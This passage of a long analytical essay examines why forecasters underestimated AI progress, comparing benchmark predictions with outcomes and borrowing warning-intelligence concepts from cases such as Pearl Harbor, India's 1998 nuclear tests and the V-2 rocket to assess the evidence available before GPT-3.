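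Two of the benchmarks involved language. MATH consists of problems from American high-school mathematics contests, and the model has to produce the answer itself. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and history, at levels from high school to professional examinations. The best score on MATH in 2021 was 6.9 percent. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7 percent by June 2022, and it reached 50.3 percent. On MMLU, the best score was 44 percent, and they expected 57.1 percent, but it rose to about 68 percent. The gain on MMLU was nearly twice what they predicted, and the gain on MATH was more than seven times what they predicted. Both results fell far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions.

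The other two benchmarks tested vision. In one, a program classifies small photographs that someone has altered slightly to fool it. In the other, it recognizes what people are doing in short videos. The result on the photographs was somewhat lower than the 70.4 percent the forecasters expected, and the result on the videos was somewhat higher than the 73.0 percent they expected. Both were within the range they had considered plausible.

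These vision questions work as a rough control. If the forecasters had been careless, or had misjudged the pace of machine learning in general, they should have missed by a similar margin on all four benchmarks, but they made large errors only on the two language ones. The control is small, though, and the photograph test is an awkward choice because it measures resistance to trickery, which often fails to improve when ordinary accuracy does. The forecasters were also too low on the video test, which was closer to a measure of ordinary ability.

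The MATH result also depends heavily on one paper. Google researchers published Minerva, the model that scored 50.3 percent, on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline. The best published score until then was about 7 percent, although the Minerva paper mentions an unpublished result of around 20 percent. If the contest had closed two days earlier, the forecasters would have looked a little too optimistic.

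Bad timing cannot fully explain the forecasters' miss, because they had predicted 52 percent on MATH for June 2025, and Minerva came close to that score about three years earlier. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a separate team with a strong record, to forecast MATH for 2026, and Minerva's 50.3 percent was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast. Samotsvety could draw a distribution of any shape, whereas the Hypermind website limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express. One experienced participant thought that a wider limit might have prevented the miss on MMLU but probably not the one on MATH.

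The smaller error on MMLU is more informative about generality. Google had trained Minerva further on a large amount of mathematical and scientific text, so it was partly a specialist. DeepMind's Chinchilla, which set the MMLU record, had no separate training for any of the 57 subjects and relied on few-shot learning. MMLU scores are a fair measure of how many subjects one model can handle, but they don't measure whether it can hold a conversation or fix a computer program. Abilities like these were much of what surprised people about ChatGPT.

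There is little evidence that machine-learning researchers would have done better. When the forecasts came in, Steinhardt thought the 2025 figure for MATH was too high, and wrote that the top of his own range might not have reached 50 percent. He believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did. The paper that introduced MATH had reported that scores were rising "very slowly with model size", and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. This was partly right, because Minerva's gains came from the extra training and from methods such as having the model write out its steps, as well as from size.

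### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested more people on more subjects. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (generalists who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. They exchanged arguments and revised their forecasts until 31 October 2022, one month before ChatGPT's release, so they had the chance to learn about Minerva before submitting their final forecasts.

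By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. One of these questions was about QuALITY, a test of comprehension of long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
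| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten, so one such result would prove little. Four in a row looks much worse, but better language models push up all four results. It is therefore probably fairer to count them as one large misjudgement by the superforecasters than as four.

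The tournament also provides a better control than Steinhardt's vision benchmarks, because its questions also covered technologies unrelated to AI. Both groups made the opposite error on green technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million. Since the superforecasters did not underestimate every new technology, there is much more reason to look for a mistaken belief about AI in particular.

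These figures also make the experts' better result on AI a little less impressive. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Perhaps the AI experts understood language models better, or perhaps specialists tend to be optimistic about their own subject and that optimism happened to be right about AI. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Members of the public did far worse, scoring about as well as a tournament participant at the 3rd percentile.

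Individual participants were also less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. This result covers all 38 questions, and the institute explains that many of them concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, where simple rules do well. It therefore doesn't show that extending trends would have predicted the progress of language models. On MATH in 2021, there was hardly any published trend, and extending it would have given a forecast even lower than Hypermind's.

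The participants made an even larger error about money, by badly underestimating what companies would be prepared to spend on training a single model.

### Whether forecasting has improved

Some forecasters adjusted. In July 2022 Steinhardt published predictions for June 2023, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, which is about as good as can be expected from two forecasts. Hypermind's forecasters, however, again predicted far too low a score on MMLU.

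The best result for forecasters so far comes from a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the beginning of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the 421 participants' predictions for the end of that year. Five questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research. The starting scores are the ones participants saw when the survey opened.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result |
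|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are large changes to predict a year ahead, and the median forecast was nearly exact on two of them. It was too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench, where some participants had assumed companies would avoid publishing alarming scores. Some participants had an advantage on FrontierMath because OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2 to 24 percent while the survey was open.

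AI Digest found this unusual group of participants mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Most had worked on or studied AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Those who expected it after 2030 forecast the benchmarks at least as accurately as the rest, which suggests that the participants had learned something about benchmarks and didn't do well only because they expected fast progress. The survey's results can't be compared directly with Hypermind's or the tournament's, because the people and questions were different.

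Participants did much worse at predicting revenue. The median participant expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling a better figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Participants also expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did. People who had become good at predicting test scores were still poor at predicting what would follow from them, which usually matters more to a government.

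Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that most forecasters had again underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that in July.

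Todd included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32 percent by the end of 2026. It was 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. The median AI Digest participant, answering more than half a year before him, had predicted the 2025 figure almost exactly. Accurate forecasts were therefore possible, but even a well-informed writer who expected faster progress than most hadn't learned to make them. Todd partly blames his uncertainty about whether a recent acceleration would last, which led him to choose numbers halfway between the old and new trends. He also underestimated small gains at low scores. On the usual curve, a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20, but he had treated it as a gain of only two points.

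His ranking of the groups deserves some caution. Anyone who always predicts fast progress will look accurate during a period of fast progress, and company leaders have commercial reasons to make such predictions. They also know about models they haven't released. The ranking might look different if progress slowed for 18 months.

The largest forecasting error Todd describes was about mathematics. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the December 2024 round of the researcher survey, asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054, slightly later than the 2023 survey's forecast of around 2050, even though ChatGPT had been out for two years. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes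 equations, which describe the flow of fluids, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. That expectation resembles the mistake about GPT-3 more than the mistake about benchmark scores, because it concerns how far an ability carries over to a different kind of task.

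## Warning indicators and the evidence before GPT-3

How much blame experts deserve for failing to foresee GPT-3 depends partly on what evidence they had. In retrospect, at least seven papers and essays from about the four years before its release seem to point towards it, but it is less clear that a careful reader could have seen this at the time. Historians of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor faced the same difficulty, and the terms they use for it come mostly from one book.

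### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941, planes from a Japanese fleet bombed the American naval base at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. According to Northridge's *Pearl Harbor*, an article for the CIA, the American military had not suspected that the fleet was there, and the losses crippled its ability to strike back for more than a year.

Investigators soon found warnings of the attack on Pearl Harbor. A Hoover Institution essay comparing it with the September 11 attacks lists several. In March 1941, a report suggested that Japan might open a war with a surprise attack on Oahu, and recommended patrols. A week before the attack, an analyst thought that changes in Japanese radio patterns might mean a large operation was under way. On 3 December, Washington learned that Japanese diplomatic posts were to destroy their codes, and on 6 December the FBI in Honolulu saw consulate staff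 burning papers. Hours before the bombing, an American destroyer detected a Japanese submarine at the harbour.

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian who worked for the RAND Corporation, argued in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) that these warnings were much harder to recognize beforehand than afterward. In her later definitions, reprinted by the consultancy SKMurphy (2018), a signal is a piece of evidence that points to an action or to an adversary's intention to take it, and noise is the irrelevant or inconsistent evidence that hides the signal.

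Much of the noise in 1941 was sound intelligence about other possible targets. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* mentions reports that pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and Japan did attack the Philippines within hours of Pearl Harbor. When Japanese diplomats burned their codes, officials could infer that war was close but not where it would begin, since the diplomats would have done the same before an attack on Manila. Earlier false alarms had also made people less attentive.

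Wohlstetter noticed that people forget the noise sooner than the signals, so later accounts make the warnings look clearer than they were at the time. A list of early papers compiled after GPT-3 has the same defect unless it includes the evidence that pointed to other outcomes.

Other explanations of Pearl Harbor rely less on noise. Northridge blamed national stereotypes and wishful thinking. Cynthia Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence* (1987), wrote that American forces could have avoided the disaster if they had used all their reconnaissance to search for the fleet. The economist Thomas Schelling, in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, worried less about skill in reading signals than about "a poverty of expectations", and thought that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which reanalyses the case with probability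 theory, concludes that even the Japanese fleet's radio silence was informative, although analysts misread it at the time. An analyst can learn from such silence only after considering what radio traffic to expect from a fleet heading for Hawaii.

### Indicator lists and diagnostic value

American intelligence agencies began asking such questions systematically in the late 1940s, around the time of the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Grabo, who spent 30 years as a warning analyst for the Department of Defense, describes how the agencies listed activities that might precede an attack. Each activity is an indicator, and evidence that it is happening is an indication, which suggests an attack without proving it.

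Analysts write an indicator list for a particular hypothesis, such as "this country is preparing to invade its neighbour", and its items might include calling up reservists or issuing ammunition to front-line units. They draw the items from logic, the country's military doctrine and its behaviour in earlier crises. Even before a real war, they expect to observe only a fraction of the indicators, and counting the observed indicators is not enough to produce a warning. The main benefit of the list is that analysts commit beforehand to what would count as evidence, which makes that evidence harder to explain away later.

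Some indicators are much more useful than others. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* of his *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Richards Heuer gives the example of a high temperature, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness it is. The diagnostic value of a sign is how much likelier it is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes CIA research that used this ratio to update the odds of an event:

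new odds = old odds × diagnostic value

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance of war, or odds of 1 to 4. Then foreign troops move to the border, which she judges twice as likely if war is coming as if it isn't. The odds become 2 to 4, or a 33 percent chance. If the country moves troops to the border every summer whatever its plans, the ratio is 1 instead of 2, and the odds stay at 1 to 4.

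Grabo and Zlotnick wrote about armies, so applying their methods to machine-learning papers takes some guesswork. There is no sign that anyone before 2020 wrote an indicator list for generality in language models. Such a list would have been difficult to write because no text predictor had ever become general, and every item would have had to come from theory. Western analysts of the Soviet army could study how it had mobilized against Hungary in 1956.

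### The public signals in date order

In the years before GPT-1, researchers judged language models mainly by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss in nats. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as unsure of the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely ones. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013) gave researchers a large shared text on which to compare scores. The paper aimed for the lowest possible perplexity, regardless of model size or training time. It also said that the benchmark would ideally include material from speech recognition or translation, so that researchers could test how much a better score helped in practice.

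In February 2016, Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues at Google reported in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* that they had lowered the best perplexity for a single model on this benchmark from 51.3 to 30.0. They used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time while keeping a running summary. Quadrupling the summary from 512 to 2,048 numbers lowered perplexity from 54.1 to 43.7, and the best models were the largest that would fit in a graphics processor's memory. The paper also mentioned that earlier models trained on film subtitles could answer simple questions about the colours of objects and facts about people.

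But there were good reasons to credit the design. The new record holder had about one-twentieth as many parameters as the old one. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it memorizes less, lowered one large model's perplexity from 37.9 to 32.2. Jozefowicz and colleagues valued better language models chiefly as components of translation, summarization and speech systems, and perplexity scores provided no evidence that the models could be more than that.

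In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (April 2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a recurrent network for a month to predict 82 million Amazon product reviews one byte at a time. They found that one of its 4,096 units, the "sentiment neuron", tracked whether a review was favourable. A threshold on that unit classified film reviews with 92.3 percent accuracy. When they held the unit at a positive value, the network wrote mostly favourable reviews, and at a negative value it wrote mostly unfavourable ones. On another set of film reviews, a simple classifier that used the whole network scored 91.8 percent, beating the record of 90.2 percent held by a combination of 30 models. This network was an earlier and different model from GPT-1, to which Gwern credits the sentiment neuron.

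The network had learned something useful without being trained to do so. But it was trained only on reviews, where the writer's opinion is probably the most helpful single fact for predicting the next word, as the OpenAI team acknowledged. On reviews of local businesses, the network did slightly worse than a simple method that counts short phrases, and increasing the labelled examples ten-thousandfold improved its accuracy by little more than one percentage point. It was also bad at judging whether two image captions had similar meanings. The team suggested training a larger model on more varied text, which roughly describes GPT-2, released two years later. In 2017, someone could just as easily have concluded that a text predictor learns only what it needs to predict the kind of text it was trained on.

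**December 2017: predictable scaling.** In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu trained systems for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on increasing amounts of data. In all four areas, error fell along a power law. Better model designs reduced the error but did not make it fall faster as data increased. This was strong evidence that researchers could count on scale to bring improvement, two years before Kaplan and colleagues published their law. It was little evidence of generality, since each system did one task and had its own training data. Error also fell most slowly for word-level language models, so scaling them looked like an expensive way to make progress.

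GPT-1's main results, published in June 2018, came from fine-tuning the model on each task, which fitted the established view that a general system needs labelled data to become useful. A clearer warning came from a short analysis near the end of the paper, which tested the model before any fine-tuning. To classify a film review, for instance, the researchers added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. Scores on several tasks like this rose steadily as pretraining went on, but they were still far below the fine-tuned scores, and people had designed the method for each task by hand.

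In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which it had built in four sizes. The model's performance on tasks it had not been trained for was uneven, but scores generally improved with size. On a set of factual questions, the smallest model answered fewer than 1 percent correctly, and the largest answered 4.1 percent. Even the largest had not finished learning from its training text, so a larger model could be expected to do better.

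Copying was the obvious alternative explanation for GPT-2's results, because the web is full of test questions and their answers. The team found that about 15 percent of the news articles in the reading comprehension test were also in the training text, but estimated that this had added no more than about one point to a score of 55. It was harder to answer the objection that GPT-2 might have picked up only a few common patterns, such as the summary that follows "TL;DR:", and that larger models might pick up only a few more.

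**March 2019: "The Bitter Lesson".** Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), argued in this essay that general methods that use growing computing power had beaten methods built on human knowledge throughout the history of AI. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week that these successes had depended on a lot of human design, and that computing power was no longer getting cheaper as quickly. Sutton did not discuss text prediction, though in hindsight the essay can seem to predict GPT-3. He could have written the same essay if GPT-3 had failed, so its diagnostic value as evidence for generality is close to 1.

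In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law for language models and advised anyone with a larger budget to spend most of it on a larger model. This advice was the nearest thing to a published plan for GPT-3. But they expected the trend to break down somewhere in a range that included the amount of computation GPT-3 would use. Readers who took the whole paper seriously had some reason to think that the curve might flatten just as OpenAI built its next model.

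### What pointed the other way

A month after Jozefowicz and colleagues published their paper, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and drew far more attention. For the next three years, the most celebrated results in AI came from games. A few weeks before GPT-2, DeepMind announced that its system AlphaStar had beaten professionals at StarCraft II, and two months after GPT-2, OpenAI's own system beat the world champions at Dota 2. These advances suggested that the way to general ability was to train agents by reward in simulated worlds. The computing power also went to games. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, GPT-3 used only about twice the estimated computation of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, so an analyst tracking the largest training runs would have been following board games.

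In language research, fine-tuned models led the leaderboards. In October 2018, Google's BERT, which learned by filling in missing words and was then fine-tuned for each task, scored about 80 on a popular collection of language tests, compared with about 73 for GPT-1. A year later, another fine-tuned Google model, T5, came within a point of the human score on a harder collection called SuperGLUE. Like the reports about the Philippines, this evidence was accurate. Fine-tuned models were better at those tests, and remained so for some time after GPT-3.

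The mistakes in language models' writing were also easy to see. The 2016 model produced a sentence about a crowd gathering at "Hever Castle on Long Beach", although Hever Castle is in the English countryside. OpenAI announced GPT-2 with a fluent news story about talking unicorns that had four horns, and said the story was the best of ten tries. The company acknowledged that the model repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. It was natural to conclude from such errors that the models could form sentences but had learned nothing about the world.

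Experienced researchers were also doubtful because they had seen earlier promises about AI fail. In 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a machine that translated some 60 Russian sentences, and its developers thought machine translation might be solved within a few years. In 1966, a committee advising the US government found machine translation was still slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most of the funding disappeared. Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. In the 1980s, companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs built from thousands of hand-written rules, and largely abandoned them within a decade. More recently, several car companies had promised self-driving cars by about 2020.

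Schelling's list of what contributes to a surprise includes an alarm that has gone off so often that someone has disconnected it. AI had such an alarm by 2019. When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model over concerns about misuse, a number of researchers dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt. Gwern recalled thinking in 2004 that advocates of scaling were practising something like numerology, at a time when no known algorithm got much better just from running on a larger computer.

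This scepticism was mostly reasonable. If enthusiasts announce a breakthrough every few years whether or not one has happened, their announcements are weak evidence of one. But this was only a reason to ignore announcements, and the GPT-2 paper also contained many measurements. A sceptic could have disregarded OpenAI's claims about the model's importance and still noticed that four models of increasing size got steadily better at tasks nobody had trained them for.

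### How far the evidence should have moved an observer

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that at the start of 2016 a well-informed researcher saw a 5 percent chance that language models would prove general, or odds of 1 to 19. One sign that is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false would raise the odds to 3 to 19, or 14 percent. Three independent signs of that strength would multiply the original odds by 27. The odds would then be 27 to 19, or 59 percent, so three fairly weak signs would have been enough to make the hypothesis more likely than not.

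The signals before GPT-3 were far from independent. Alec Radford of OpenAI was an author of four of the seven works. More importantly, most of the works reported versions of one finding, that larger models trained on more data make better predictions. Someone who had already accepted this would not have been much surprised by another paper showing it, whichever hypothesis was true.

Zlotnick describes a similar problem with troop movements. In his example, a large country threatens a small one and then moves troops to the border. The movement would be strong evidence of invasion if the only alternative were that the large country would leave its neighbour alone, but the earlier threats have already ruled that out. The remaining alternative is that it wants to intimidate its neighbour without invading. It would move troops for that purpose too, so the movement has almost no diagnostic value,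 although critics will later call it an obvious warning.

"Language models will not become general" also covers two possibilities. Scaling might stall, so that larger models stop improving, or it might keep working but produce only fluency, meaning ever more convincing text without general ability. Suppose the researcher initially gives a stall an 80 percent chance, fluency alone 15 percent and generality 5 percent. Three papers then appear in turn, each showing that a larger model predicts text better, a result five times as likely under either fluency or generality as under a stall.

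| | Scaling stalls | Fluency only | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| After one paper | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| After two | 14% | 65% | 22% |
| After three | 3% | 73% | 24% |

As before, the first paper raises the researcher's estimate for generality from 5 to 14 percent. The third barely changes it. The estimate cannot pass 25 percent no matter how many of these papers she reads, because they don't distinguish generality from fluency, and she initially thought fluency was three times as likely as generality.

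Testing a model on tasks it had not been trained for could resolve that question, which a loss curve could not. If GPT-2's results were two to three times as likely under generality as under the alternatives, which seems about right for scores that were low but rose with model size, they would have raised the researcher's estimate from 24 percent to between 39 and 49 percent. A more sceptical colleague who started at 1 percent, with the same 15 percent for fluency, would have ended at no more than about 16 percent.

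Given numbers like these, a careful person in early 2020 could have doubted that GPT-3 would be general, but treating the possibility as negligible would have been much harder to justify. The estimate also depends heavily on the probability a person started with, which the papers could not supply, so two reasonable people could have read everything and still disagreed.

### Missing, mismeasured or discounted

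The most useful indicator, a measure of few-shot learning, did not exist. The GPT-2 team had already put worked examples into the prompt for translation and factual questions, mainly to show the model what form the answer should take. They did not publish how the scores changed as they added examples, or whether larger models made better use of them. Brown and colleagues published those results with GPT-3 and found that larger models gained more from the examples. The same test on the four sizes of GPT-2 might have given a year's warning, or it might have shown nothing, since GPT-2 mostly lacked the ability.

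Researchers watched perplexity and leaderboards closely, but these were poor measures of generality. GPT-2 set records on seven of eight standard language-modelling datasets without training on any of them. The exception was the largest, the billion-word benchmark, where its perplexity was about 42, while the best specialized system had reached about 22 (lower is better). The most general model looked mediocre there because the benchmark used shuffled sentences, so a model could gain nothing from understanding a paragraph.

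The problem persisted with GPT-3. Gwern thought it odd that the standard benchmarks had largely missed such a leap. He wrote that nobody would have expected the model's jokes and stories from its scores at predicting old newspaper text, completing passages or identifying what a pronoun refers to. The few-shot results might have prepared someone for them, "but only if you already thought meta-learning was important" (meta-learning means learning how to learn new tasks). On the SuperGLUE leaderboard, GPT-3 looked like a huge and expensive model that did slightly better than BERT, which dated from 2018. It averaged 71.8 with a few examples in the prompt, compared with 69.0 for a fine-tuned version of BERT and 89.0 for the leading fine-tuned system.

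GPT-2's ability to do tasks it hadn't been trained for was a better indicator, but people discounted it, even though newspapers around the world covered the model. The survey that Zhang and colleagues ran later in 2019 suggests that researchers saw such progress as evidence of better writing rather than of general ability. Gwern had read the scaling papers but still expected the curves to bend before 100 billion parameters, because several large models from other companies after GPT-2 had seemed disappointing.

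Mismeasurement therefore seems the better explanation for the years up to 2018, when hardly anyone outside OpenAI was testing language models on tasks they hadn't been trained for. Discounting is the better explanation from February 2019. Mismeasurement would look much less important if other laboratories had privately tracked such tests since 2017 and still dismissed the idea. The case for discounting would be weaker if most researchers in 2019 knew GPT-2 only from its unicorn story and had never seen the results by model size. This is quite possible, and the survey did not ask what they had read.

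## Mirror imaging and shared assumptions

Someone who knew GPT-2's results in 2019 and still dismissed the idea of a general text predictor could have misjudged what a much larger model would do, or assumed that nobody would pay to train one. Intelligence scholars call the first kind of mistake a shared assumption, a belief about how the world works that is so widely held in a field that people read contrary evidence to fit it. They call the second mirror imaging, which means predicting another actor's behavior by assuming that it reasons and chooses as you would.

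In the strict sense, "mirror imaging" is a mistake about somebody's choices, though writers sometimes use the term for any failure of imagination. Strictly, then, it can describe a misjudgment of the people who decided to train a neural network, but not a failure to foresee that the network would pick up French from a few megabytes of text, because the network didn't choose anything.

Heuer told CIA analysts in *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, the last chapter of his book, not to fill gaps in their knowledge by assuming that a foreign government would act as Americans would. Experienced analysts tend to resent the suggestion that they do this. Jack Davis, who worked at the CIA for half a century, partly took their side in an essay that Bruce (2016) reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*. Many of the analysts who misjudged Khrushchev before the Cuban missile crisis had studied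 Soviet leaders for years. But they did not fully understand how he weighed risks, and they filled the gaps with what would have made sense to them. They later learned that Khrushchev thought defying American warnings was less dangerous to his own position than refusing his generals' demands to catch up with the American nuclear arsenal.

### India's nuclear tests

India began a series of nuclear tests on 11 May 1998, and American intelligence had given no warning. According to Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for Congress, the Hindu nationalist BJP had taken office that March on a manifesto promising to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official inquiry, told reporters that American officials had expected the party to treat its platform as Western politicians treat theirs, as something they might not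 act on after the election. They also couldn't see why any government would give up economic benefits in order to test. But the BJP meant what it had written, and Jeremiah thought it was in a hurry because its previous government had lasted only 13 days.

People outside the government made the same mistake. Best quotes the scholar Marshall Bouton, who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* after the election that the BJP was unlikely to antagonize the United States "by going openly nuclear". Bouton was reasoning from public information about what the BJP could risk, so a shortage of satellite photographs can't explain his error.

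Mirror imaging was only part of the failure. In 1995 the United States had detected preparations at the same test site and pressed India to stop, and its protests may have shown the Indians what American satellites could see. In 1998 a small circle of officials planned the tests and hid the preparations, while Indian leaders assured American visitors that they would do nothing hasty. When a reporter asked how much of this was an American failure and how much an Indian success, Jeremiah answered "about equal". The manifesto was also weaker evidence that India would test than it looks now, since every major Indian party wanted to keep the nuclear option.

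The diagnosis would be weaker if analysts had considered what the BJP stood to gain from testing and had been misled only by the concealment. Jeremiah said some of them would claim to have done that, but he thought they had still reached the answer that a decade of earlier data had led them to expect.

### The V-2 dispute

In 1943 the British government had to decide whether Germany was building a long-range rocket. Basil Collier tells the story in *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history of the war. Agents and prisoners had reported trials around Peenemünde on the Baltic coast, and in June reconnaissance aircraft photographed what looked like rockets there. British experts mostly assumed that the fuel was cordite, a solid propellant they knew well. Not knowing the real fuel and misjudging the size of the objects in the photographs, they estimated that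 the rocket weighed 60 to 100 tons, whereas the V-2 actually weighed nearly 13 tons.

Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, did not believe the estimate. He argued that the Germans were unlikely to spend their efforts on such an unwieldy weapon, and that the rockets lying uncamouflaged at Peenemünde were probably a hoax to cover some other project, possibly a flying bomb. Duncan Sandys, the minister in charge of the investigation, replied that such a hoax would be absurd because it would most likely provoke a heavy raid on a very valuable research station.

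Cherwell made both kinds of mistake. The weight estimate came from a shared assumption about fuel and had nothing to do with what Germans were like. His conclusion that they wouldn't build such a thing was mirror imaging, or close to it, because he judged the project by what would have seemed sensible in London.

Late that summer a British fuel expert, I. Lubbock, answered the fuel question by accident when he visited the United States and saw liquid fuels and a pump that could force them into a rocket's combustion chamber. Within days of returning, he sketched a liquid-fuelled rocket of about the right size, and ten of the eleven members of a scientific committee agreed that such a rocket could reach 200 miles. In October Cherwell still expected the whole affair to prove "a mare's nest", but he was still thinking of a rocket of about sixty tons.

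Sandys (1943) had handled the same ignorance better in a report of 26 August. He didn't know what fuel the Germans had, but he wrote that a range of 200 miles or more was "by no means impossible" if they had developed a new one with a very high energy content.

Correcting the weight estimate would have removed most, though probably not all, of Cherwell's objection. Even at 13 tons, the V-2 was a costly way to deliver a warhead of about one ton. The flying bomb carried roughly the same load, and Germany could make it much faster and more cheaply. A British planner might have had good reasons to reject the rocket, but the German army built it anyway.

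### Would anybody pay for scaling?

The argument about scaling was also partly technical and partly about other people's choices. Gwern estimated in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train, more than five researchers cost per year. Gwern reported that many researchers thought it absurd to spend a hundred times as much on one model, and wanted the field to concentrate on methods that needed less computing power. If they expected companies to make the same choice, they were mirror imaging. A professor might well prefer five colleagues to one model, but $5 million is a small sum for a large technology company and trivial for a defence ministry.

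Gwern compares this with a story the physicist Edward Teller told about Niels Bohr. In 1939 Bohr said that nobody could separate the uranium needed for a bomb without turning the country into a gigantic factory. When he came to Los Alamos years later, he told Teller that he had been right: "You have done just that." Bohr had estimated the scale of the effort fairly well, but the American government undertook it anyway.

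Gwern's account is weak evidence about machine learning because it names no researchers and openly mocks them. Gwern's own forecast is more useful. In 2020 Gwern believed that scaling worked and that models with trillions of parameters would cost only $10 million to $100 million, but thought it unlikely that many organizations would join an arms race. Many did, so a person could be right about the technology and still underestimate what others would spend on it.

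The best recorded forecast on the subject comes from the tournament that closed on 31 October 2022. According to Planned Obsolescence, both the superforecasters and the experts predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. If GPT-3 cost $5 million in 2020, those forecasts imply that the record cost would rise by 35 to 43 percent a year.

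Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. If so, OpenAI had already passed the bottom of the range for 2030 when it finished training the model, about two months before the forecasts closed. Stanford University's AI Index later estimated the computing cost at $78 million, so Altman may have been counting more than the final training run. But the same index estimated the cost of Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, at $191 million, which exceeded the top of the range about six years early. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in 2025, cost about $490 million.

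Cotra disagreed with the tournament's forecast in 2023, predicting that the largest training run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. If Grok 4 was the most expensive run of that year, her prediction was too high by a factor of two. Companies now disclose so little about costs that there may have been more expensive ones.

Discussion made the experts' forecast worse. A reader who checked the tournament's full report commented on the essay that the experts had started much higher than the superforecasters and lowered their forecast after the two groups exchanged arguments. The superforecasters raised theirs, but by a smaller amount. Another reader suspected groupthink. The experts may also have deferred to people with better records on other subjects, which is often sensible but in this case made them less accurate.

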